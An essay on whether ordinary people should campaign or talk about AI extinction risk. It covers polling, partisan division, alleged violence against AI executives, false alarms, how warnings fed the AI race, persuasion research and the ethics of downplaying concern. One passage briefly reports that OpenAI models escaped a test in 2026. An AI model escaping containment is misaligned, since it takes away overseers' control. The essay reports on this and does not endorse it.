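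Insiders' successes in 2023 weren't entirely the result of private persuasion either. They came in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when newspapers were full of warnings and politicians wanted to be seen acting. It is still hard to tell what influenced each decision. Bruce Reed, the White House aide who oversaw the executive order, said Biden had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

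### Telling the causes apart

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test, researchers resigned with warnings, and heads of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times. When a politician calls for controls on AI, the reason might be any of these events, or it might be a large number of messages from constituents.

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast was almost the same in Pew's February survey as in AP-NORC's in September. The questions weren't identical, but there is little sign that it rose sharply in between. If officials have become more willing to act since the summer, a change in how many people want a slowdown probably isn't the cause. The incidents or the expert warnings are more likely causes, though people who already wanted a slowdown may also have begun to care about it more. Regular polls asking which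 issues decide people's votes would help show whether they have.

Company interests are easiest to rule out as the cause of a decision when the public gets its way against a united industry. Gilens and Page observed that business groups seldom take opposite sides on a proposal, but AI companies sometimes do. Because Anthropic supported SB 53, it is hard to know how much the public contributed to that law. The data-centre votes are much better evidence of public influence, because nearly everyone in the industry wanted the opposite result.

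ControlAI could run the most useful test itself by randomly dividing the members of Parliament it has not yet briefed into four groups. One would get a briefing, another letters from constituents, and a third both, while the last would get neither for a few months. Researchers could then count who asked questions in Parliament, signed statements or voted for a bill. Every member would have heard about the same incidents and expert warnings, so those could not explain a difference between the groups. If briefings worked just as well without the letters, the case for leaving persuasion to specialists would be stronger. If letters made a large difference, people with no expertise would have a good reason to write.

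Researchers cannot experiment on a prime minister or the head of an AI company to test whether public pressure changes their decisions. They will instead need memos, emails and interviews with former staff, preferably written or recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Later explanations are a poor guide to what changed a leader's mind, because politicians like to say that they listened to the public and companies like to say that they acted on principle.

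## Whether public campaigning does harm

Even if public pressure changes some decisions about AI, it could do more harm than good. Critics fear that campaigning will turn AI risk into a partisan issue, drive somebody to violence, lose people's trust if no disaster follows, or attract more people and money to building the technology. Some of these dangers come mainly from organised campaigns, while others can come from anyone who talks about the subject.

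### Party division

Few voters have time to study a technical subject, so many take their cue from politicians. If one party's leaders adopt a cause, the other party's supporters may turn against it without having heard any new argument. This happened with climate change in the United States. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap used ten years of Gallup polls to show that Republicans became less likely to believe in global warming while the evidence for it got stronger.

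| Share of Americans who said | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have begun (2001) | about 60% | about 50% |
| The effects of global warming have begun (2010) | about 70% | about 30% |
| They are more concerned than excited about AI (Pew, 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |

The partisan gap in the AP-NORC poll is about twice as wide as the partisan gap on climate was in 2001. But a majority of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, and the two AI questions differ too much to show that the parties' views diverged in a year.

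The parties are closer on safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup poll, about nine in ten Democrats and eight in ten Republicans wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed development. They differ more on whether they trust the government to regulate AI. Pew found the same year that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do it well. That is roughly what one would expect under a Republican president who promotes AI, and it may also explain why fewer Republicans say that AI is moving too fast. If so, campaigners have done little to cause that gap.

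Public campaigning could still widen the partisan divide over AI risk. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that Democratic politicians appeared in it far more often than organised sceptics. They concluded that many Republicans had been reacting against Democrats. A campaign whose best-known allies are Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez runs the same risk, although AI's critics also include Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn.

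Individuals staying silent wouldn't keep AI out of party politics, because the industry already pays for election campaigns and Congress has to vote on AI laws. Ordinary conversation is also less likely than a campaign to divide people. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a Republican who hears about the risk from a Republican friend has no reason to treat it as a Democratic cause.

### Two cases of alleged violence

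Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone, and that nothing lawful will stop them, may conclude that attacking them is justified. Critics of AI campaigners point to two recent cases.

The first involves Stop AI, a small San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on human-level AI and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, came from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that she had kicked them out because they wanted to break the law in protest. In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall. He thought people shut down when they get too scared, and he began to move the group away from talking only about extinction. Morgan (2026) reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning session that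 November.

Kirchner then allegedly assaulted Hall and suggested giving up nonviolence. According to the group's statement, quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Stop AI blocked his access to its funds, expelled him and told police he might be a danger to AI developers. Members met him later that day and did not think he was an immediate threat. On 21 November they found his home unlocked and empty. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff there to shelter in place. He was still missing in April 2026, so no court had examined the allegations.

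The second case is the attack on Sam Altman's home. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property before dawn on 10 April 2026 and set fire to the top of a gate. About an hour and a half later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found kerosene on him and a document about "our impending extinction" that listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The attack injured nobody.

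Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to charges including attempted murder, and he could face life in prison if convicted (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). A judge kept him in custody as a danger to the public but accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*). In June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel, in case he had an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

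ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that the accused man had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers weren't asking for that at the time. They say he was suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August but did not rule on his guilt or motive.

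His known links to campaign groups are limited. He joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. One from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he was never a member. He also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Moderators told him it would, and he stopped posting. PauseAI condemned the attack and banned his account. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that a moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped after realising investigators might need them.

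### Do warnings radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on campaign groups merely for existing. He pointed out that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after people ignored their complaints. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

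The Kirchner case supports arguments on both sides of whether public campaigning does harm. Stop AI once carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", and one of its founders allegedly became dangerous. But he seems to have broken with the group just as it was softening its apocalyptic message. Its members also noticed the change in him and warned the police, whereas a man who had reached the same conclusions alone might have had nobody watching him.

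Even if the court accepts that Moreno-Gama was ill, the warnings may have influenced him, since someone in a psychotic state may seize on whatever fear is around. His document was about extinction rather than other concerns about AI, such as electricity bills. Still, about three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and hardly any have attacked anyone because of it. The risk that a given warning leads to violence must be tiny, though there are too few cases to estimate it.

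Transformer argues that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe did not lead to the attacks on oil executives one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate campaigners have told the public that a handful of companies might kill everyone within several years.

If campaigners stayed silent, people would still hear that AI could cause human extinction, because heads of AI companies have warned of it themselves. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Hostility to him does not depend on fear of extinction either. Many of those who cheered the attack on social media were outside the AI safety world and appeared to be angry at billionaires.

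Campaigners have some control over what they say to strangers. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. Unlike a podcaster, someone talking to a friend can often see whether the listener is in a crisis. They can also say that attacking people is wrong and wouldn't stop a race among several companies and countries.

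### The radical flank effect

Violence could also turn the public against peaceful campaigners, though experiments suggest that the opposite can happen. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. Support for the moderate group went up when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it pursued a radical agenda by ordinary means.

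The moderates had not changed, but participants identified with them more because they looked more reasonable next to people who smashed things.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory when they surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.9%, though other news that week may have contributed.

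Violence in real politics has had worse results. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. He found that peaceful protests tended to raise the Democratic vote nearby, and estimated that violent ones in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Both this finding and that of Simpson and colleagues can be right, because Wasow measured votes for a party and they measured support for a moderate group. A firebomb might make PauseAI look sensible and still help a politician who promises to crack down on activists.

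The contrast also depends on people seeing the moderates as a separate group, the condition Leicht thinks AI safety can't meet. The experiments made this easy by describing the two groups side by side, but a newspaper reader has to tell PauseAI from Stop AI. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, but it organised a protest outside OpenAI with Kirchner in February 2024, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

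After the threat of November 2025, Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* to explain how the groups differ, but PauseAI supporters complained that even this guide labelled them "anti-AI". ControlAI is easier to tell apart because it holds no demonstrations.

The attack has had no visible effect on opinion so far. The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast hardly changed between February and September. This is weak evidence, because news about OpenAI's escaped models came out during that period and could have hidden a loss of sympathy.

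Peaceful disruption, such as blocking a road, is different from violence. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% of 120 academics who study social movements thought disruptive tactics were effective for causes with high public awareness and support. Only 30% thought so for well-known causes with little support. Slowing AI down is popular, but most people know little about what the campaigners want, so AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. These are the academics' opinions, and many stressed that whether disruption works depends on the circumstances.

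### False alarms

People may stop listening to someone who keeps warning them about things that don't happen. Tornado warnings are a good test of this because about three in four are false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such pattern when they surveyed 4,162 residents of the American southeast. People there had little idea how many local warnings had been false, and the actual number didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. Simmons and Sutter had the advantage of counting deaths and injuries, since people don't always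 do what they tell a survey. Research on hurricanes also points to a weak effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that most residents of the Carolinas who had been through an apparently needless evacuation in 1996 did not cite it as a reason to stay put when the next storm came that year.

The most useful evidence for AI campaigners is a laboratory study in which Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people make repeated decisions about winter weather, using advice that was sometimes wrong. More false alarms made participants somewhat less willing to follow the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing weather helped more than reducing false alarms. People seem to forgive a false alarm if the forecaster told them beforehand that the event might not happen.

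These findings apply only partly to warnings about AI. A tornado warning covers a particular place for less than an hour, so everyone can see when it fails, and a forecaster who gets one wrong can get another right within days. A warning that AI may cause extinction at some unknown time never visibly fails. This protects the speaker's credibility for a while, but sceptics can fairly complain that nothing would prove the speaker wrong.

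Many AI warnings give dates or describe particular products, and these can turn out to be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have mocked the episode ever since. Anyone who repeats Geoffrey Hinton's view that Congress has "maybe a year" takes a similar risk. If the year passes without incident, it would be better to admit the mistake than to explain it away. Climate scientists who avoided conceding errors, for fear of helping their opponents, ended up helping them more when the errors came out.

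Staying silent can also reduce trust. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it had missed tornadoes or raised false alarms. If an AI disaster short of extinction happened and the public learned that specialists had privately expected it, people would have good reason to distrust the specialists' next piece of advice.

A campaign has more to lose from a failed forecast than a private person does. If the organisation is well known, newspapers will quote the forecast for years, and the damage to its reputation may spread to other groups.

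### Encouraging the race

The fear that warnings speed up AI has the best historical evidence of the four. In 2010, DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel at a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped create, and he became one of their first backers. Google bought the company in 2014. That August, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early the next year, Altman also recommended the book and wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

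In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They announced OpenAI that December, and its backers promised $1 billion. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI.

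The pattern continued when a group worried about safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder whom Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded of the danger, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million.

Warnings about AI helped create at least two of today's leading AI companies. It is much harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Google already owned DeepMind, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept such models unreleased for longer, or another company might have released one soon afterwards.

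This history is a poor argument for leaving AI risk to specialists, because the warnings that backfired circulated among specialists, investors and technology executives. No mass campaign existed in 2015. The listeners who did the damage accepted that AI was dangerous, decided that somebody would build it regardless, and had the money and skill to try to be first. Wider public opposition might have made that decision harder.

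Warning that AI could be powerful does less to encourage its development now that technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it and investors have already heard the claim. Such warnings are more likely to encourage governments. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence. An official who hears only that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon may well want one. Campaigners therefore need to explain their view that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the country that built it first would gain nothing.

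A private conversation rarely carries this risk, since most people cannot start an AI company. But a friend who is a gifted engineer or has a fortune to invest may take the warning as a reason to join or fund an AI laboratory.

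## What one person's conversations can achieve

People judge how serious a danger is partly by watching each other, so someone who never hears a friend or colleague mention AI risk may reasonably take the silence as a sign that there is little to worry about. The 2022 commenter concluded that telling people about AI risk does nothing to reduce it, because hardly any of them will found an AI company or become alignment researchers. That reasoning leaves out the effect a conversation can have on how seriously other people take the risk.

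### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people react to a possible emergency. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or in groups of three. According to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College, the researchers let white smoke in through a vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

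Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. But somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. If each group member had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups. In another version, a student sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one student in ten reported it.

The students who stayed said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam, or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had apparently looked to the others for a clue and seen them sitting calmly. Three uneasy people can reassure one another this way. This is an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't. Latané and Darley also blamed what FORRT's *Bystander Effect* calls diffusion of responsibility, in which each person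 assumes somebody else will act.

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in a 2017 essay. He argued that a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, but it lets people leave without looking foolish. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, he thought there would be no such signal for artificial general intelligence. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to the essay, agreed that most dangers come without an alarm, because somebody has to go to the expense of setting one up.

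According to *The "Everyone Can't Be Wrong" Prior causes AI risk denial*, people follow what they see others do more than what they think others believe. The essay is somewhat dated, since a prime minister and several heads of AI companies have now warned about loss of control. Still, a person can read those warnings and then spend the day among colleagues who behave as usual. If the essay is right, a friend may care less about how alarming you sound than about whether you have ever written a letter or gone to a meeting about AI risk.

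Bystanders aren't always so passive. When researchers watched security-camera footage of street fights in three countries, at least one onlooker stepped in about nine times out of ten. But a fight is much easier to recognise than a fire behind a vent, and AI risk is harder to recognise than either. The students also had the obvious option of fetching somebody within a minute, whereas anyone who decides that AI is dangerous still has to work out whom to tell.

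### What people think other people think

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) measured pluralistic ignorance about climate change in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They asked 6,119 American adults to guess how many other Americans held various views, then compared the guesses with polls.

| View | Americans who hold it | Average guess |
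|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| For a carbon tax, with other taxes cut | 67% | 37% |
| For solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| For all-renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| For a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Education barely helped. People with doctorates underestimated support by 27 percentage points on average, and people who had never finished high school by 28. They were no better at guessing opinion in their own state. Sparkman told Princeton University (2022) that people fall into a trap in which they support a policy, assume others don't, and conclude there is little they can do.

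The polls may exaggerate the gap. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* draws on list experiments in Germany and the United States, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. This lets sceptics answer honestly without revealing their scepticism, and more of them seem to do so. Even so, real support would have to be far lower than the polls report for the average guess to be right.

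In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how such a mistake could reinforce itself, a process she called the spiral of silence. People who think they are in a minority keep quiet to avoid isolation, which makes their view look rarer and discourages others who share it from speaking. Evidence for this is fairly weak. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and two colleagues combined 66 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.1 between thinking that others agree with you and being willing to speak. The link was stronger in the conversations that matter here, those with family, friends and neighbours.

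People may also overestimate the social backlash they would face for speaking up. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025) found in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* that people expect their political allies to judge them more harshly for changing their minds than the allies actually do. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* that this fear leads people to hide their new views.

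Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of AI risk, which would ask people what share of the public worries about extinction and compare their guesses with the polls. The nearest study, *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025), covers 20 policies meant to protect future generations. Americans underestimated public support for them by 28 to 46 percentage points, and correcting the mistake made people more supportive themselves. But none of the 20 policies concerned AI, and several were measures hardly anyone would oppose, such as checking that government money is spent honestly.

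The gap was smaller for how far ahead people care. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, found that the average American felt some moral concern for the next 28 generations, while the average guess about other Americans was 21.

The one study that covered AI, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), found a mistake in the opposite direction. In a survey and three laboratory experiments, people underestimated how much others liked AI, and this made them less willing to use it themselves. Correcting that mistake would make people more comfortable with AI. However, someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear superintelligence. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans used AI for research and 80% were at least somewhat concerned about it.

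A worried person can truthfully tell a friend, whichever party the friend supports, that most Americans are concerned about AI and want rules for it. But they can't assume that all their friends are secretly frightened.

Many people may think public opinion makes no difference, even if they judge it correctly. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted advanced AI to develop slowly under heavy regulation, but a majority expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway. Telling such people that others agree with them won't help much unless they also hear what those others could do.

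Politicians misjudge the public too. *Americans and policymakers underestimate endorsement for the most popular climate solution narrative* found that 500 local policymakers greatly underestimated how many people wanted both personal and political action on climate change. A larger study found that state politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than those constituents really were, possibly because Republicans had been more likely to contact them. A conversation that leads someone to write to a legislator could therefore correct a mistake that a conversation between friends alone can't.

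### Can one person change another's mind?

In a 2019 study, Danielle Lawson and colleagues tested whether children could make their parents more worried about climate change. Some middle-school pupils in North Carolina took a course on climate and local wildlife, and interviewed their parents about changes they had noticed in the weather. The researchers surveyed 292 parents before and after, on a scale from −8 (not at all concerned) to +8 (extremely concerned). Concern rose in both groups, but more among parents whose children took the course. It rose most among fathers and conservatives, and daughters were more persuasive than sons. Among parents whose children took the course, the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from about 4.5 points to 1.2.

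A child has advantages that a friend lacks, such as years of trust and no suspicion of a political motive. The children also had help from a teacher and a planned set of activities. The study didn't follow the parents long enough to show whether the concern lasted into later years.

In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment in Miami in which canvassers talked with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked each voter about a time when someone had judged them for being different, listened without arguing, and connected the experience to how transgender people are treated. Voters in a comparison group talked about recycling. The first group became about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, and the change lasted at least three months.

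Larger trials found smaller effects. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three experiments with 6,869 voters, on attitudes to transgender people and to immigrants without legal status. In the immigration experiment, conversations that used arguments alone did not change attitudes. Adding a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, enough to move a typical voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. This is still better than most campaigning. The same two researchers pooled 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero.

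The method may work better on prejudice than on AI risk, because nearly every voter can remember being judged unfairly and none has lived through losing control of a superintelligence. A speaker could ask about a more familiar experience, such as a time when a company's software made a decision that nobody would explain or reverse.

A conversation reaches more than one person only if the listener passes it on. In 2008 David Nickerson, of the New Mexico polling experiment, published a test of this. Canvassers in Denver and Minneapolis visited households with two voters and urged whoever opened the door to vote. About 60% of the effect on that person carried over to the other voter. That is a large share, but the second voter lived in the same house and only had to vote within days. A belief about AI probably wouldn't spread as easily to a colleague, and then to the colleague's brother.

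### A worked example

Suppose each person who becomes convinced of the danger convinces 0.6 others on average. One convert leads to 0.6 more people, who lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 people, including the first. If each person convinced an average of 1 or more others, the total would keep growing until no one was left to convince.

Suppose someone spends 40 hours a year on such conversations. Each takes an hour, one listener in ten is convinced, and one convinced person in ten writes to a legislator. These figures are assumptions, and none comes from a study of AI.

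| Others convinced by each convert | People per first convert | People convinced in all | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 | 4 |

Near the bottom of the table, small changes in the assumed figure have a large effect on the total, so anyone can get a high total by assuming 0.9. Long chains also take time. If each step takes six months, a figure of 0.9 produces only about 4 people per first convert after two years, rather than the eventual 10. A figure of 0.6 produces 2.3 by then, which is close to its final total.

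Converts also spend time persuading others. If one listener in ten is persuaded, a convert needs six hour-long conversations to convince 0.6 people on average. Persuading the ten people in the middle row therefore takes 100 hours, 40 from the first speaker and 60 from the converts. If friends were no easier to persuade than voters in the larger doorstep trials, the success rate might be nearer 3 in 100, and each convert would need 20 conversations. Few people who have just become worried about AI will have that many, so 0.6 looks optimistic.

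The same 40 hours could probably produce more letters if the speaker talked to people who are already worried. Most Americans say they are, so the speaker often wouldn't need to convince them first. If one in five agreed to write after an hour's conversation, with some help on the draft, the speaker would get eight letters instead of one.

Writing your own letter takes about an hour and produces as many letters as the 40 hours in the middle row. A second letter to the same legislator adds much less. You can also respond to official consultations. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes research on the United States, Australia and Colombia, where fewer than 1% of citizens took part in consultations on AI and the governments rarely showed that the comments had changed anything.

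Someone could also work 40 hours of overtime and donate the money. At $30 an hour after tax, that comes to $1,200, which would pay for 20 hours of an advocate's time if employing one costs $60 an hour.

Full-time work amounts to about 1,900 hours a year, far more than informal conversations take up. ControlAI's three-person team won the public support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians, which no one could expect to achieve by talking to friends. Anyone who wants such a job and could do it well would almost certainly achieve more by taking it.

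A listener who changes careers could also matter more than all the letters. If each of the ten convinced people had a 1 in 480 chance of spending a year on AI risk full time, together they would add an expected 40 hours or so of specialist work, as much time as the first speaker put in. But a random friend is very unlikely to become a specialist. There are only about 1,400 in the world, fewer than one for every 100,000 Americans who worry that AI threatens human survival. A friend who drafts legislation or tests software for a living is a much better prospect, though an hour explaining which jobs exist may help that friend more than an hour on why AI is dangerous.

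Friends would often have spent the hour counted against a conversation in these comparisons having dinner together anyway. Talking about AI for a few minutes at that dinner takes almost no extra time, so it can be worthwhile even if it achieves very little.

### Advice on talking to friends

Two campaigning organisations have published advice for such conversations. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, and replacing jargon with plain terms, such as "human extinction" for "existential risk" and "keeping AIs under human control" for "alignment". Speakers are also advised to mention real incidents, explain how they became worried, admit what they don't know, ask what the other person thinks, and offer something to do, such as writing to a representative.

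ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* gives similar advice but offers more suggested wording. It suggests comparing AI with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose builders have to think about safety before anything goes wrong. It also provides quotations from scientists and heads of AI companies. For example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%.

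Both organisations advise starting with things the listener already cares about. This is a little surprising from ControlAI, which talks to members of Parliament directly about extinction. The advice fits the idea that officials and the public need different approaches, but ControlAI may also have found that friends are quicker to end a conversation than officials are to leave a meeting.

The doorstep trials provide some support for the advice to listen and to tell a personal story. The advice to end with something practical fits the research on fear messages, which work better with a believable remedy. ControlAI's "bridging" technique, in which the speaker acknowledges an objection and then returns to a prepared message, is harder to defend. Politicians do this in interviews, and listeners tend to notice. The Center for AI Safety warns that people shut down when someone treats them as a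 potential convert, and a friend who raises a doubt about AI risk would probably prefer an answer.

Some of the reassurance is also out of date. The Center for AI Safety suggests mentioning that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release, but the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name in 2025. Anyone who cites the institute as a reason for hope should check what it does now.

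### Two conversations that went badly

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written and lectured on AI risk for years, often ends up in difficult conversations when friends ask what he has been doing lately. He refuses to make the situation sound better than he thinks it is, so the conversation turns dark. His friends become kinder as it gets darker, which annoys him. They don't believe in the danger, so they try to help with his state of mind.

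He has tried three responses. Changing the subject keeps the conversation pleasant, but he feels he is wasting a chance to discuss something important. If he talks about solutions, his friends ask about China, Trump and market forces, and conclude that he has no workable plan. He has also told friends outright that they are treating AI risk as his problem to solve, when it is everybody's problem. At least one of those conversations turned sour.

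A commenter pointed out that the remark about the boat assumes what the friend doubts. Häggström agreed that the remark rarely helps. He also imagined the reverse situation, in which a religious friend feared that a sibling would go to hell for being in a same-sex relationship, and thought he would find it very hard not to sound condescending. Another commenter compared warning people about AI to evangelism, and recommended sharing the feelings behind the worry and being willing to change one's own mind.

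Häggström wants these talks to stay pleasant and never to miss a chance to persuade, but he may have to give up one of those aims. Under the assumptions above, it takes ten hours of conversation on average to convince one person, so dropping the subject for an evening makes little difference. Even a friend who was only being kind now knows that someone they respect is seriously worried.

The other account comes from a technical AI safety researcher in Britain who mostly avoids the subject at pubs and parties. On a flight to California, the researcher told the passenger in the next seat about looking for ways to stop an untrusted AI from misbehaving, but didn't mention that the AI might try to kill everyone. A full answer would have led to a long argument, and the researcher wanted to read and nap. Saying "we're all going to die" and then refusing to discuss it seemed rude.

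After five years of arguing about AI risk, the researcher could predict most of the objections and was tired of answering them. When a younger member at a PauseAI meetup began explaining extinction risk to a man who had hardly heard of it, the researcher was glad to sit and listen. Newcomers may be better suited than specialists to explaining the risk, since they still find the questions interesting and remember what first convinced them.

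A tired specialist could also say, "I think it's very dangerous, but I'd rather not get into it tonight," and name a book. That takes ten seconds and leaves the other person free to look into it. It won't always end the discussion, though. By the researcher's own rule, anyone who brings up a subject in casual conversation should mostly expect to answer questions about it, so the specialist might still have to answer some.

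## Whether it is right to downplay one's concern

Häggström won't make the situation sound better than he thinks it is, even when the truth spoils an evening with friends. The person who asked about this in 2022 thought it would be a lie to say they were fine, but wondered whether it might be acceptable to say they were only "mildly concerned" if that got more people to care.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will lead to catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Her friend Dan, who hasn't followed the subject, asks how she feels about AI, and she says she is "mildly concerned."

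### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a lie. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), you lie when you tell another person something you believe to be false and intend them to believe it. It is still a lie if they don't believe you, or if what you said turns out to be true.

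Ruth's answer is hard to classify because it describes a feeling. If she loses sleep over AI, she is more than mildly concerned, and she has lied to Dan. But after several years of believing the 30% figure, she may have got used to it and not feel much on an ordinary day. Her answer is then true, but Dan will still conclude from it that she thinks the danger is small.

When someone deceives with a true statement, philosophers usually call it misleading, or paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Some writers would call her answer a lie too. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok counted any statement made in order to deceive as a lie.

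If Ruth says nothing about her views, Dan won't know them, but that doesn't make him mistaken about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between ignorance and error with someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia and someone who thinks it is Riga. But *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* treats deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the other person to a false conclusion.

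Polite formulas are a special case. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" deceives nobody if both of them know it means she doesn't want company. "I'm fine" often works the same way, but "mildly concerned" sounds like a considered answer, so Dan has no reason to look for another meaning. "Fine" may therefore be the more innocent of the two, contrary to what the asker thought.

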